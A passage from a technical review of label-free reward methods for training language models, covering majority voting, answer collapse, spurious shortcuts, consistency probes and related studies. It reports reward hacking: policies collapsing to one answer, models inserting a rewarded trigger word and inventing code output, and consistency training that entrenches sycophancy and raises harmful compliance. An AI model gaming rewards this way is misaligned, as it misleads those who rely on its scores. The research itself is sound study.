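The arithmetic of GRPO explains the last two rows. In the eight-rollout example, correcting the over-rewards leaves every rollout with a reward of 0, so the problem produces no update. Removing every over-reward therefore has the same effect as skipping every problem with a wrong majority. Correcting the under-rewards instead raises the three correct rollouts to a reward of 1, while the four with the wrong majority answer keep their reward of 1. All seven then have an advantage of +0.38, so the policy still learns the wrong answer alongside the right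 one.

The second experiment had more over-rewards to correct than under-rewards, because a wrong majority always has at least as many rollouts as the correct answer, and far more once the policy has sharpened. The first experiment is stronger evidence because it held the total noise constant. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar but smaller effect in code generation. A model scored 20.8 without noise, 16.0 when most errors were under-rewards and 14.6 when most were over-rewards, with the same loss of signal in both noisy cases.

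Training on majority votes also eliminated many correct answers in the arithmetic task. Before training, the model gave the correct answer at least once in 16 attempts on 89.2% of the test problems. After training, it did so on only 60.2%, although its average accuracy rose from 41.5% to 57.4%. Because 60.2% and 57.4% are so close, the model must have been either nearly always right or always wrong on most problems. Training on the true answers instead raised the share of problems solved at least once to 95.5% and average accuracy to 93.2%.

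### How wrong votes can cancel out

TTRL passed the accuracy of its initial majority votes, which it could not have done if a wrong majority always strengthened itself. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this improvement by looking at whole batches of problems. A training step adds up the updates from every problem in the batch and applies the total to the same parameters. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own rollouts caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems caused the rest.

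Wilson and colleagues compared the vote's update with the one that true answers would have produced from the same rollouts. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority. By a first-order estimate, the vote's combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them. The remaining question is how far the wrong votes turn the update away from the correct direction. Let $R$ be the size of the part that points elsewhere, relative to the true-answer update. Then

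$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,c_e}{1+(B-1)\,c_g}$$

where $B$ is the number of problems in the batch and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction with a wrong majority. The typical sizes of one problem's error and one problem's true update are $s_e$ and $s_g$. The average alignment between the errors on different problems is $c_e$, and between their true updates $c_g$. An alignment of 0 means that they share no direction.

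Suppose that 30% of majorities are wrong, that errors and true updates are equally large, and that $c_g=0.02$. If the errors share no direction ($c_e=0$), the wrong majorities rotate the update by about 27 degrees in a batch of 8 problems and 12 degrees in a batch of 256. Larger batches reduce the angle further. If the errors are as aligned with one another as the true updates are, the angle never drops below 17 degrees, however large the batch.

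The measured errors had almost no common direction. On problems where the majority answer was wrong, their average alignment was 0.0002, no higher than with a random reward, compared with 0.0066 for the updates from true answers. With five models, the estimated direction of the majority-vote update in a very large batch matched that of the true-answer update to within sampling error.

Wilson and colleagues then deliberately corrupted true rewards. Flipping 20% of them at random did not change the direction of the large-batch update (a cosine of about 1). Flipping the same share by a rule that penalised long correct responses and rewarded short incorrect ones reduced the cosine to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31%, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

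Improvements can therefore spread between problems. The model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH500. After 20 steps of training on majority answers to other problems, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would change.

Even so, training on true answers taught the model more. On MATH500, training on majority votes raised the single-answer accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base by 23.7 points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from true answers. But it raised the accuracy of the model's 64-sample majority by only 2.6 points, against 9.9 with true answers. Training on votes had mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more consistently. Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap.

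These runs lasted about 20 steps. Wilson and colleagues expect wrong votes to cause more harm when the same misconception affects several problems, or when training repeats the same problems until errors accumulate. TTRL repeats problems up to 80 times.

### The correct-answer extinction window

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through such repeated training. They ran TTRL on three models and four sets of mathematics problems, making 30 or 60 passes through each set in batches of only eight problems. For each problem, they compared the share of correct rollouts at the first three checkpoints with the share at the last five.

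A problem counts as *degraded* if at least half its rollouts were correct at first and the share then fell by more than 20 percentage points. It counts as *learned* if fewer than 15% were correct at first and at least half were at the end. Pooling the three models on AIME 2025 and MATH500, Lin and colleagues classed 21.6% of problems as degraded and 0.7% as learned. Another 44.5% were reliably correct throughout.

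The definitions exaggerate this contrast. A problem that improves from 20% to 100% isn't "learned", because it started too high, while one that drops from 80% to 59% is "degraded" even though its majority answer is still correct. The pooled figure also hides large differences between models, as the results on MATH500 show:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
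| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.2% | 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Lin and colleagues attribute Qwen3-4B's resistance to its early accuracy. The model already reliably solved 74.4% of its problems at the first checkpoints, so the majority votes mostly reinforced correct answers.

The damage went unnoticed because average accuracy rose for all three models. For example, if 20 out of 100 problems fall from 60% correct to 10%, 60 rise from 75% to 100%, and the rest stay the same, the average rises by five percentage points. Anyone who sees only the average will conclude that training worked, although the model now rarely solves 20 problems that it used to solve more than half the time.

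Averaging cannot explain the Llama row, however. Lin and colleagues report that its degraded problems lost 63 points on average, which alone would lower overall accuracy by 34 points. For accuracy to rise by 8 points, the remaining problems would have had to gain about 91 points on average, and hardly any improved that much. The categories come from rollouts during training and the accuracy from separate test responses, but this difference shouldn't produce such a large discrepancy. The 53.8% is reasonable evidence that many problems got worse during training, but poor evidence of how many the final model gets wrong.

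To see when the damage happens, Lin and colleagues tracked the *flip rate*, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It rose early in training, while votes were still split among several answers, then fell sharply as the votes settled on one. Test accuracy began to fall only afterwards. On the MATH500 problems where the Llama model ended up degraded or had been wrong all along, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at the start and almost never in the last third of training. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the correct-answer extinction window.

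The flip rate is attractive as a warning sign because it needs no answer key. TTRL-Guard, a modified version of TTRL, uses it to weaken or skip risky updates. But a falling flip rate indicates only that the votes are settling, not whether they are settling on the right answer.

Sharpening each problem separately cannot easily produce these losses, because the formula for the optimum strengthens a correct answer that starts with a clear majority. For a problem to go from mostly right to mostly wrong, updates from other problems must have changed the policy's answer, and Lin and colleagues suggest that training on hard problems damages easier ones. Wilson and colleagues' formula may explain why they saw so much more damage. In a batch of eight, wrong votes have little chance to cancel, and the same ones recur on every pass. The two studies also used different models, so batch size and repetition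 may not fully explain the difference.

### Votes that share the same errors

Majority voting is appealing largely because of a result about independent voters. If 63 people each have a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 95% of the time. A language model with 60% accuracy, however, may answer the same 60 questions out of 100 correctly in every rollout and repeat the same wrong answer to each of the other 40. Its majority answer is then right 60% of the time, regardless of the number of rollouts.

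Rollouts for one problem are independent draws from the same distribution, so extra rollouts only confirm a wrong majority, as Wang and colleagues pointed out. If a question has two possible answers and the correct one has a probability of 40%, it wins the majority vote 32% of the time with five rollouts but only about 5% of the time with 63.

Different models share errors too, so a majority vote across several models can still favor a wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards and measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Across 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a leaderboard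 run by Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company, architecture and size. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

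Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people may well fall for the same ones. This affects how shared errors are explained, but a wrong option that gets the most votes still wins, whatever makes it tempting. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models used as judges carried only about as much information as two independent votes. Under the usual formula for correlated votes, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, this corresponds to a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.44.

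Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade others. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong. A reward based on agreement with another model would have the same two faults, unless something outside the models checked the answers.

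### One answer for every question

The most extreme shared error is to give the same answer to every question. A policy that always answers 42 gets the maximum reward from a majority vote, the same as a policy that solves every problem.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed something close to this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among 32 rollouts, with 16 problems per step, and tested it on competition problems outside the training set. For several hundred steps, the model kept pace with one trained on true answers. On two of the three training sets, its best accuracy roughly matched that model's. On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final level that training on true answers reached, and then collapsed.

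As accuracy fell, the agreement reward jumped and the policy moved sharply away from the starting policy. After the collapse, the model wrote what looked like random tokens, followed by nearly the same final answer for every problem. A certainty reward would have given the random text a low score because of its high entropy, but the majority vote did not depend on that text. Training on the easier MATH problems ended in a similar collapse after more than two passes.

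*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder collapse, in which the model consistently put a wrong answer in the final box but its reasoning remained largely structured. The model's scores on programming and general-knowledge tests were about the same before and after the collapse. The damage may have been limited because the reward applied only to the boxed answer, or because the runs stopped before the reasoning broke down.

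Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a policy learns to give the same answer to every problem when that is easier than solving them. Two of their experiments support this. When they kept only the easiest third of DAPO, training remained stable for three passes and reached about the same accuracy as training on the whole set with true answers. The results were similar whether they identified easy problems with the answer key or by the size of the majority.

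In the other experiment, they took all the labels from the starting policy's votes and kept them unchanged. Giving the same answer to every problem then gets no reward wherever the label differs, so the policy can't raise its reward by ignoring the question. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was similar to that of ordinary voting. However, the labels still included every wrong majority answer from the starting policy. With a different model, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen starting policy were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced much less of the update that true answers would have given.

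## When the signal follows a feature that merely goes with correctness

A policy can agree with itself by giving the same answer to every problem or by applying one simple rule to them all, and that rule may often be right. A *spurious correlation* is a link, found in the training problems, between correctness and a feature that doesn't make answers correct, such as an answer's length. If such a feature influences the model's answers more than the model's knowledge does, a self-derived reward strengthens that influence.

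### A shortcut that wins the vote

Suppose every question has a longer and a shorter option, and the longer one is correct on 70% of questions. Being correct multiplies an option's odds under the policy by 2, and being longer multiplies them by 4. If the longer option is correct, the policy picks it at odds of 8 to 1. If the shorter one is correct, the two effects oppose each other, and the policy still picks the longer one at odds of 2 to 1. A majority vote over enough samples therefore selects the longer option every time.

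| Questions | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after complete sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Longer option correct (70%) | 89% | 100% |
| Shorter option correct (30%) | 33% | 0% |
| *All* | *72%* | *70%* |

Average accuracy falls by only two points, which is easy to mistake for noise. But on 30% of the questions, every rollout now gives a wrong answer and receives the maximum reward. On a new test where the longer option is correct only half the time, the policy's accuracy falls from 61% to 50%, no better than guessing.

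If the strengths were reversed, with 4 for knowledge and 2 for length, the vote would be right on every question and training would raise accuracy from 82% to 100%. The longer option is correct on 70% of questions in both cases.

The effect of a single training step is more lopsided than the table suggests. Write the log-odds of choosing the longer option as $a+bs$, where $a$ is the preference for length, $b$ is the strength of the policy's knowledge, and $s$ is $+1$ if the longer option is correct and $-1$ if it isn't. A small step that raises the average vote reward changes them by

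$$\Delta a\propto 0.7\cdot\tfrac{8}{81}+0.3\cdot\tfrac{2}{9}\approx 0.136,\qquad \Delta b\propto 0.7\cdot\tfrac{8}{81}-0.3\cdot\tfrac{2}{9}\approx 0.002$$

The fractions are $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the longer option. Correct votes strengthen both the preference for length and the influence of knowledge, while wrong votes strengthen the preference for length and weaken the influence of knowledge. The preference for length therefore grows 55 times as fast as the influence of knowledge, or about 5 times as fast with GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Using an answer key swaps the two growth rates, so the influence of knowledge grows 55 times as fast as the preference for length.

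Large batches don't help here. Every wrong vote pushes the policy towards longer options, so the errors add up instead of cancelling as they did in the experiments by Wilson and colleagues.

In mathematics, the feature can be as simple as a particular answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a majority-voting run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base in which nearly all rollouts eventually answered 1. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1.

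*What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (2026) gives an example from a model that answers questions about sound. The model received ten seconds of whistling and had to pick the tune from four nursery rhymes. After GRPO training it correctly answered "Mary Had a Little Lamb", and the standard evaluation counted this as better audio understanding. But it gave the same answer when the researchers replaced the recording with silence. Without the four options, it answered "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star".

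That title appeared whenever the question contained "nursery rhyme" or "children's song", with or without the whistling, and never when the question avoided those terms. The untrained model also tended to give that title in response to those terms, but it sometimes gave other answers. One case can't establish how much of the overall gain came from such tendencies. Replacing the recording with silence is a useful test because a model that gives the same answer without the recording probably wasn't using it.

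### Why consistency cannot identify truth

True statements don't contradict each other, so it is tempting to search for truth by searching for consistency. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from Burns and colleagues, does this with a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. CCS turns a question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then trains a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activations, to give each statement a probability of being true. The training uses no labels and minimises

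$$\mathcal L=\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" statements. The first term is zero when they add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this loss cannot single out truth. A probe can output $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$, where $h$ is any yes-or-no feature of the question, such as whether it contains the letter q. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero on every question.

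A second theorem covers imperfect probes, using a version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities symmetrically. For any probe and any other way of sorting the questions, there is a probe with exactly the same loss that sorts them that way. This new probe is the original with both probabilities subtracted from 1 on every question where the two sortings disagree.

These theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that such a probe can be simple. To test what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and trained probes on the activations of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. With ordinary prompts, CCS and two standard statistical methods, PCA and k-means, separated positive reviews from negative ones well. With the added words, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and PCA and k-means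 separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. CCS did the same from many of its random starting points.

A more realistic version introduced Alice, an expert whose opinion everyone copies, and gave her a random opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who answers questions about companies incorrectly because she dislikes capitalism, but it did not include her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave wrong answers about companies but stayed accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly still gave correct answers.

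Probes trained with true labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answers. The unsupervised methods found a more prominent feature. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this feature could have been whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than Alice's belief itself.

Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency tests to have the same problem. Representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues think there are probably many such truth-like features, whereas Burns had suggested there might be few enough for people to list them and identify the right one.

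### From probes to rewards

The theorem's argument also applies to rewards. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns one answer to each question. A policy that always answers $h(x)$ earns the highest possible agreement reward whether or not $h$ is right, just as the policy that always answers 42 does. If it also always produces the same text for a given question, it earns the highest possible entropy reward. The argument fails for a reference-likelihood reward, because changing $h$ does not change the reference answer.

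The experiments are weaker evidence about rewards than about probes. A probe starts from random parameters and can learn any prominent feature, even one that doesn't affect what the model would say, whereas sharpening strengthens tendencies the policy already has. The word "Banana" would therefore distort an agreement reward only if it changed the model's answers. Alice's opinion is more likely to distort the reward because a model may defer to it, although reasoning before answering gives the model a chance to reach its own conclusion.

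### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) answer Farquhar and colleagues with a stronger kind of consistency. Their method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a whole set of examples true or false and scores the set $D$ by

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-\mathcal I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how confidently the pretrained model can infer each label when its prompt contains all the others. $\mathcal I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between predictability and consistency. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then adds or changes one label at a time, repairs contradictions, and usually keeps a change only if the score rises. The researchers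 then fine-tune the model on the labels.

| Task | ICM | Labels from people or an answer key | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to GSM8K problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better chatbot response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Identifying which blog author is male | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

People got only 60% on the blog task. Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train a reward model, which they used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another reward model scored this assistant about the same overall as an assistant trained with human labels, higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

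These results are much better than those of CCS, but mutual predictability can still select the wrong feature. Suppose the model assigns each true label a probability of 0.8 given the others. If the labels instead mark the longer option as correct, it might assign each one 0.99. Over 1,000 examples, the true labels have a total log-probability of −223 and the length labels −10. Always choosing the longer of two options also produces no contradictions, so the method selects the length labels.

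Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept must be *salient* to the model, meaning that the model readily associates it with the task. To demonstrate this, they made pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance because the wanted concept wasn't salient. The length example has the opposite problem, since the model finds an unwanted concept too salient.

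*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defends this family of methods as a form of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training labels in an overly complicated way. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to a set of answers. It treats the full training process as semi-supervised, with true labels used at some point. Those labels can rule out wrong rules, and coherence can then help choose among the rest. Without labels, nothing rules out the preference for length, which is also a simple rule.

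*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, suggests that the benchmarks were easier than they looked. On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on the model's first guesses, after removing contradictions, worked almost as well as fine-tuning on true labels. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled example came within a percentage point of a prompt with correctly labelled ones.

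With more than ten times as much training data, true labels added about 10 points. Most of the simple methods gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. The TruthfulQA results may also be inflated, because the consistency rule grouped answers that had the same true label. If the model correctly labelled one obviously false answer, the rule could then label the rest of its group correctly.

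Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code and the original settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would require true labels.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of salient features unrelated to correctness. They showed Llama 3.1 8B one correct and one incorrect solution to each grade-school problem, and attached an irrelevant feature to one of them at random. When the feature was a statement that a professor agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

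They also tested whether the methods could tell if political statements were factually correct. All the methods except some that combined many PCA probes agreed more closely with the statements' political leaning than with the facts. Methods that learned from true labels on an easier task also failed, so a few labels from elsewhere don't necessarily help. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics.

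Their tests did not include ICM, which is slow, or any fine-tuning, and the models answered without reasoning first. The results show that salience can make several related methods fail, but they don't measure how often it would mislead a policy in reinforcement learning. Canavan and colleagues also warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people need these methods most when they have no true labels to check against.

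### Making misbehaving models more consistent

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested how consistency training affects models that already misbehave. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied a consistency procedure and measured the misbehaviour again.

Five of their seven procedures fine-tune the model on its own outputs:

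- Self-confidence samples three responses and keeps the one with the highest mean log-probability, which is also a common certainty reward.
- Diverse decoding generates responses in different ways and uses a separate ranking model to choose one.
- Multi-view consistency keeps a response only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format.
- Self-refinement has the model revise a draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its own response, and puts the score in the training text.

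The other two procedures, BCT and ACT, pair a neutral prompt with one that contains a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong answer. BCT trains the model to respond to both prompts as it did to the neutral one, and ACT trains it to have the same activations on both. The table shows results over all seven procedures, then the average percentage-point change in the rate of misbehaviour for BCT and ACT.

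| Trained misbehaviour | Runs where it decreased | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how a task is graded | 63% of 175 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment: broadly harmful behaviour after narrow training, such as on risky financial advice | 72% of 160 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation: rating a restaurant by an incidental word in the review | 50% of 173 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
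| Sycophancy: confirming a user's wrong arithmetic | 25% of 174 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency suppresses brittle behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of praise and confirmation, while reward hacks varied widely. As support, they report that responses from models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Because this compares two models, it is only indirect evidence of how stable the behaviour is within one of them.

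Consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama base models but had almost no effect in the instruction-tuned versions (−0.2). Earlier studies had found that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the models those studies started with, whose answers to neutral prompts were mostly sound. This explanation agrees with the sharpening account.

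The results for spurious correlations, the behaviour closest to the length example, had no consistent direction. This could happen if a rule dominates in one model and is weak in another, but the study did not test this explanation.

To predict whether selecting by score will increase or reduce misbehaviour, Africa and Mani define $\eta(s)$ as the share of responses with score $s$ that are misaligned. They prove that choosing the highest-scoring of $k$ responses increases misbehaviour if $\eta$ rises with the score and reduces it if $\eta$ falls. In most of their measurements, however, $\eta$ varied by less than 10 percentage points. Taking a single response also reduced reward hacking about as much as choosing among several.

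Much of the reduction therefore probably came from fine-tuning on the model's own text, regardless of the score, much as random rewards can raise accuracy. A control supports this: training on a single greedy response per prompt reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points. It left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7), whereas choosing responses by self-confidence increased sycophancy by 4.2 points and revising them through self-refinement increased it by 7.8. The choosing or revising therefore seems to cause the rise in sycophancy.

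The four categories don't cover one side effect, a rise in scores on StrongREJECT, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs.

### What makes a wrongly rewarded feature learnable

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) controlled the rewarded feature directly. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a correct checker, then introduced faults into the checker. Some of the faulty checkers also rewarded any response containing a chosen trigger word, whatever its answer. The table shows accuracy on new sums.

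| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rewards responses containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Rewards responses containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and mostly continued with sound arithmetic. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code that nothing executed, then made up its output. Once every response contained the trigger, all rewards were equal, so the "Certainly" models stopped improving. The "python" models had already learned to respond in a way that gave wrong answers, and occasional steps with the correct checker only slowed their collapse.

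Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

$S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*$ is the advantage each would have received from the correct checker. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are better than average. They trained OLMo3-7B separately on 51 three-word triggers, including these four:

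| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

"Reason step by" occurs in the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared less than half as often. Correct answers also earned rewards, and the model learned to give them without the phrase.

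Gupta and Joshi summarise these results by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name both factors but don't multiply them, and the product ranks the four triggers badly. "To the result" has the highest product, yet its final reward is 0.21 below that of "let me verify", whose product is negative. The results better fit a rougher rule, in which frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage cause collapse, rare ones tend to disappear, and triggers with a positive conditional advantage hold accuracy at a plateau.

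How reliably the trigger earns a reward also matters. When "python" earned a reward only half the time, training was almost normal. A simple explanation is that solving the sum always earned 1, while the trigger earned 0.5 on average. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends on the correct checker and doesn't change with the fault. When the trigger earned a reward 80% of the time, the Qwen model started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. An instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python" trained normally even when the word was always rewarded.

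The overall error rate did not predict these results well. With a checker that accepted any answer within a certain distance of the true one, accuracy reached a plateau. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range, so that the checker accepted near misses on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start but gave worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B. One-sided errors all push the model in the same direction, towards either overestimating or underestimating, much as the wrong votes in the length example all favour longer options.

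By the same calculation, choosing the longer option in that example has a conditional advantage of about +0.10 and an initial frequency of 82%. The rule predicts a plateau, and accuracy does level off at 70%. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the faulty word checkers still rewarded every correct answer, which helped the model abandon rare, harmful triggers. Majority voting, by contrast, gives correct answers no reward on problems where the wrong feature wins the vote. But a rare feature seldom wins, so it is unlikely to spread unless something else makes it more common first.

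## How long the gains last and how to measure the gap

A test score taken after training cannot show how long a gain will last or whether the reward caused it. Models trained longer with majority votes as the reward have lost their early gains, and some models improve even when their rewards are random.

### Training on 17,000 problems

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes over the roughly 17,000 DAPO problems, and ran the same training with true answers for comparison. Each step used 64 problems with eight rollouts each. They tested the policy by sampling 32 answers to every problem in three sets of competition problems.

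At first, training on the votes worked as well as training on the true answers, or slightly better. The agreement reward then kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy both fell, so without an answer key the decline would have looked like further progress. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, reward accuracy dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

He and colleagues then varied four settings, one at a time:

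| Setting | Effect on majority-vote training |
|---|---|
| Problems per update | With 64, training was most stable. With 1, it collapsed within 20 steps. |
| Rollouts per problem | With 32, training collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With 8 or fewer, it lasted the whole pass. |
| Sampling temperature | At 0.6 or 0.8, label accuracy became unstable early. At 1.2, training stayed stable for longer but reached a lower peak than at 1.0. |
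| KL penalty | A small penalty delayed collapse only slightly. |

They attribute the first result to stale rewards. If the program updates the policy after every problem, the later updates in a batch use votes from a policy that has already changed. But this setting also means 64 updates per batch instead of one. If a step means one batch, 20 steps contain 1,280 updates, so the policy may have collapsed early simply because it had been updated more often.

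They attribute the second result to a stronger majority signal from more rollouts. The sharpening formula has no term for the number of rollouts, but a larger vote identifies the policy's most common answer more reliably, so successive updates are less likely to undo one another.

Combining the most stable settings delayed collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. He et al. conclude that engineering choices affect when collapse happens but not whether it does. Their evidence supports this well for the settings they tried, though they tuned those settings on a single small model.

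In single passes through four problem sets, accuracy had clearly declined by the end of training on the sets of 40,000 and 56,000 problems, but was still steady or rising after the sets of 8,000 and 17,000. At 64 problems per step, however, a pass takes about 125 steps on the smallest set and about 875 on the largest, so the larger sets may have done worse only because training on them lasted longer.

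### Small sets of problems

A better test of size keeps the number of steps fixed. He and colleagues drew random subsets of DAPO and trained on each for exactly 600 steps, with 32 problems per step:

| Problems in the set | Passes through the set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

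They trained on each of the three smallest training sets with three random seeds. All the runs on 512 problems collapsed. None of the runs on 32 problems did, even though they repeated each problem the most, so repetition alone cannot cause collapse. In those runs, the rollouts soon agreed almost completely and the true reward stayed high.

Training on the 40 AMC 2023 problems without their answers was also stable. Accuracy rose on those problems and on AIME 2024, which the training did not use. He et al. therefore recommend self-derived rewards for test-time training, as in TTRL.

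Their most surprising run used 32 problems chosen because the starting policy's majority answer was wrong. They sampled 64 responses to each candidate problem and kept the problems where a wrong answer had more than 40% of the votes. During training, the pseudo-labels came from votes among only eight rollouts, and one or two were correct at a few early steps. None were correct after step 100. The policy converged on its wrong answers, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved.

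The proposed explanation is localised overfitting. The policy can learn its preferred answers to a few problems through small changes that leave its general behaviour alone, but learning them for hundreds of problems requires changes to that general behaviour. As evidence, He and colleagues report that after 600 steps, the average KL divergence from the starting policy on the training problems was 0.057 for the set of 32 problems and about twice that for the set of 512.

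This evidence is weak. By their formula, which covers the whole response, a policy that goes from 50% agreement to nearly 100% must have a divergence of at least $\log 2$, or 0.69. The reported figures are therefore probably averages per token, and the total change also depends on response length. The figures also come from the training problems, while the explanation concerns behaviour on other problems. The policy trained on 512 problems had collapsed by the end, so the collapse could have caused its larger divergence. Measuring divergence on unrelated problems, before accuracy starts to fall, would be a more direct test.

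There is also no general limit between 128 and 512 problems. Zuo and colleagues trained on the 500 problems of MATH500, and accuracy rose over ten passes. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, several thousand problems, and training stayed stable for three passes. Difficulty and the starting policy evidently matter as well as size. Lin and colleagues found that performance on individual problems can get worse even when the average on a small set is stable.

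### The model collapse step

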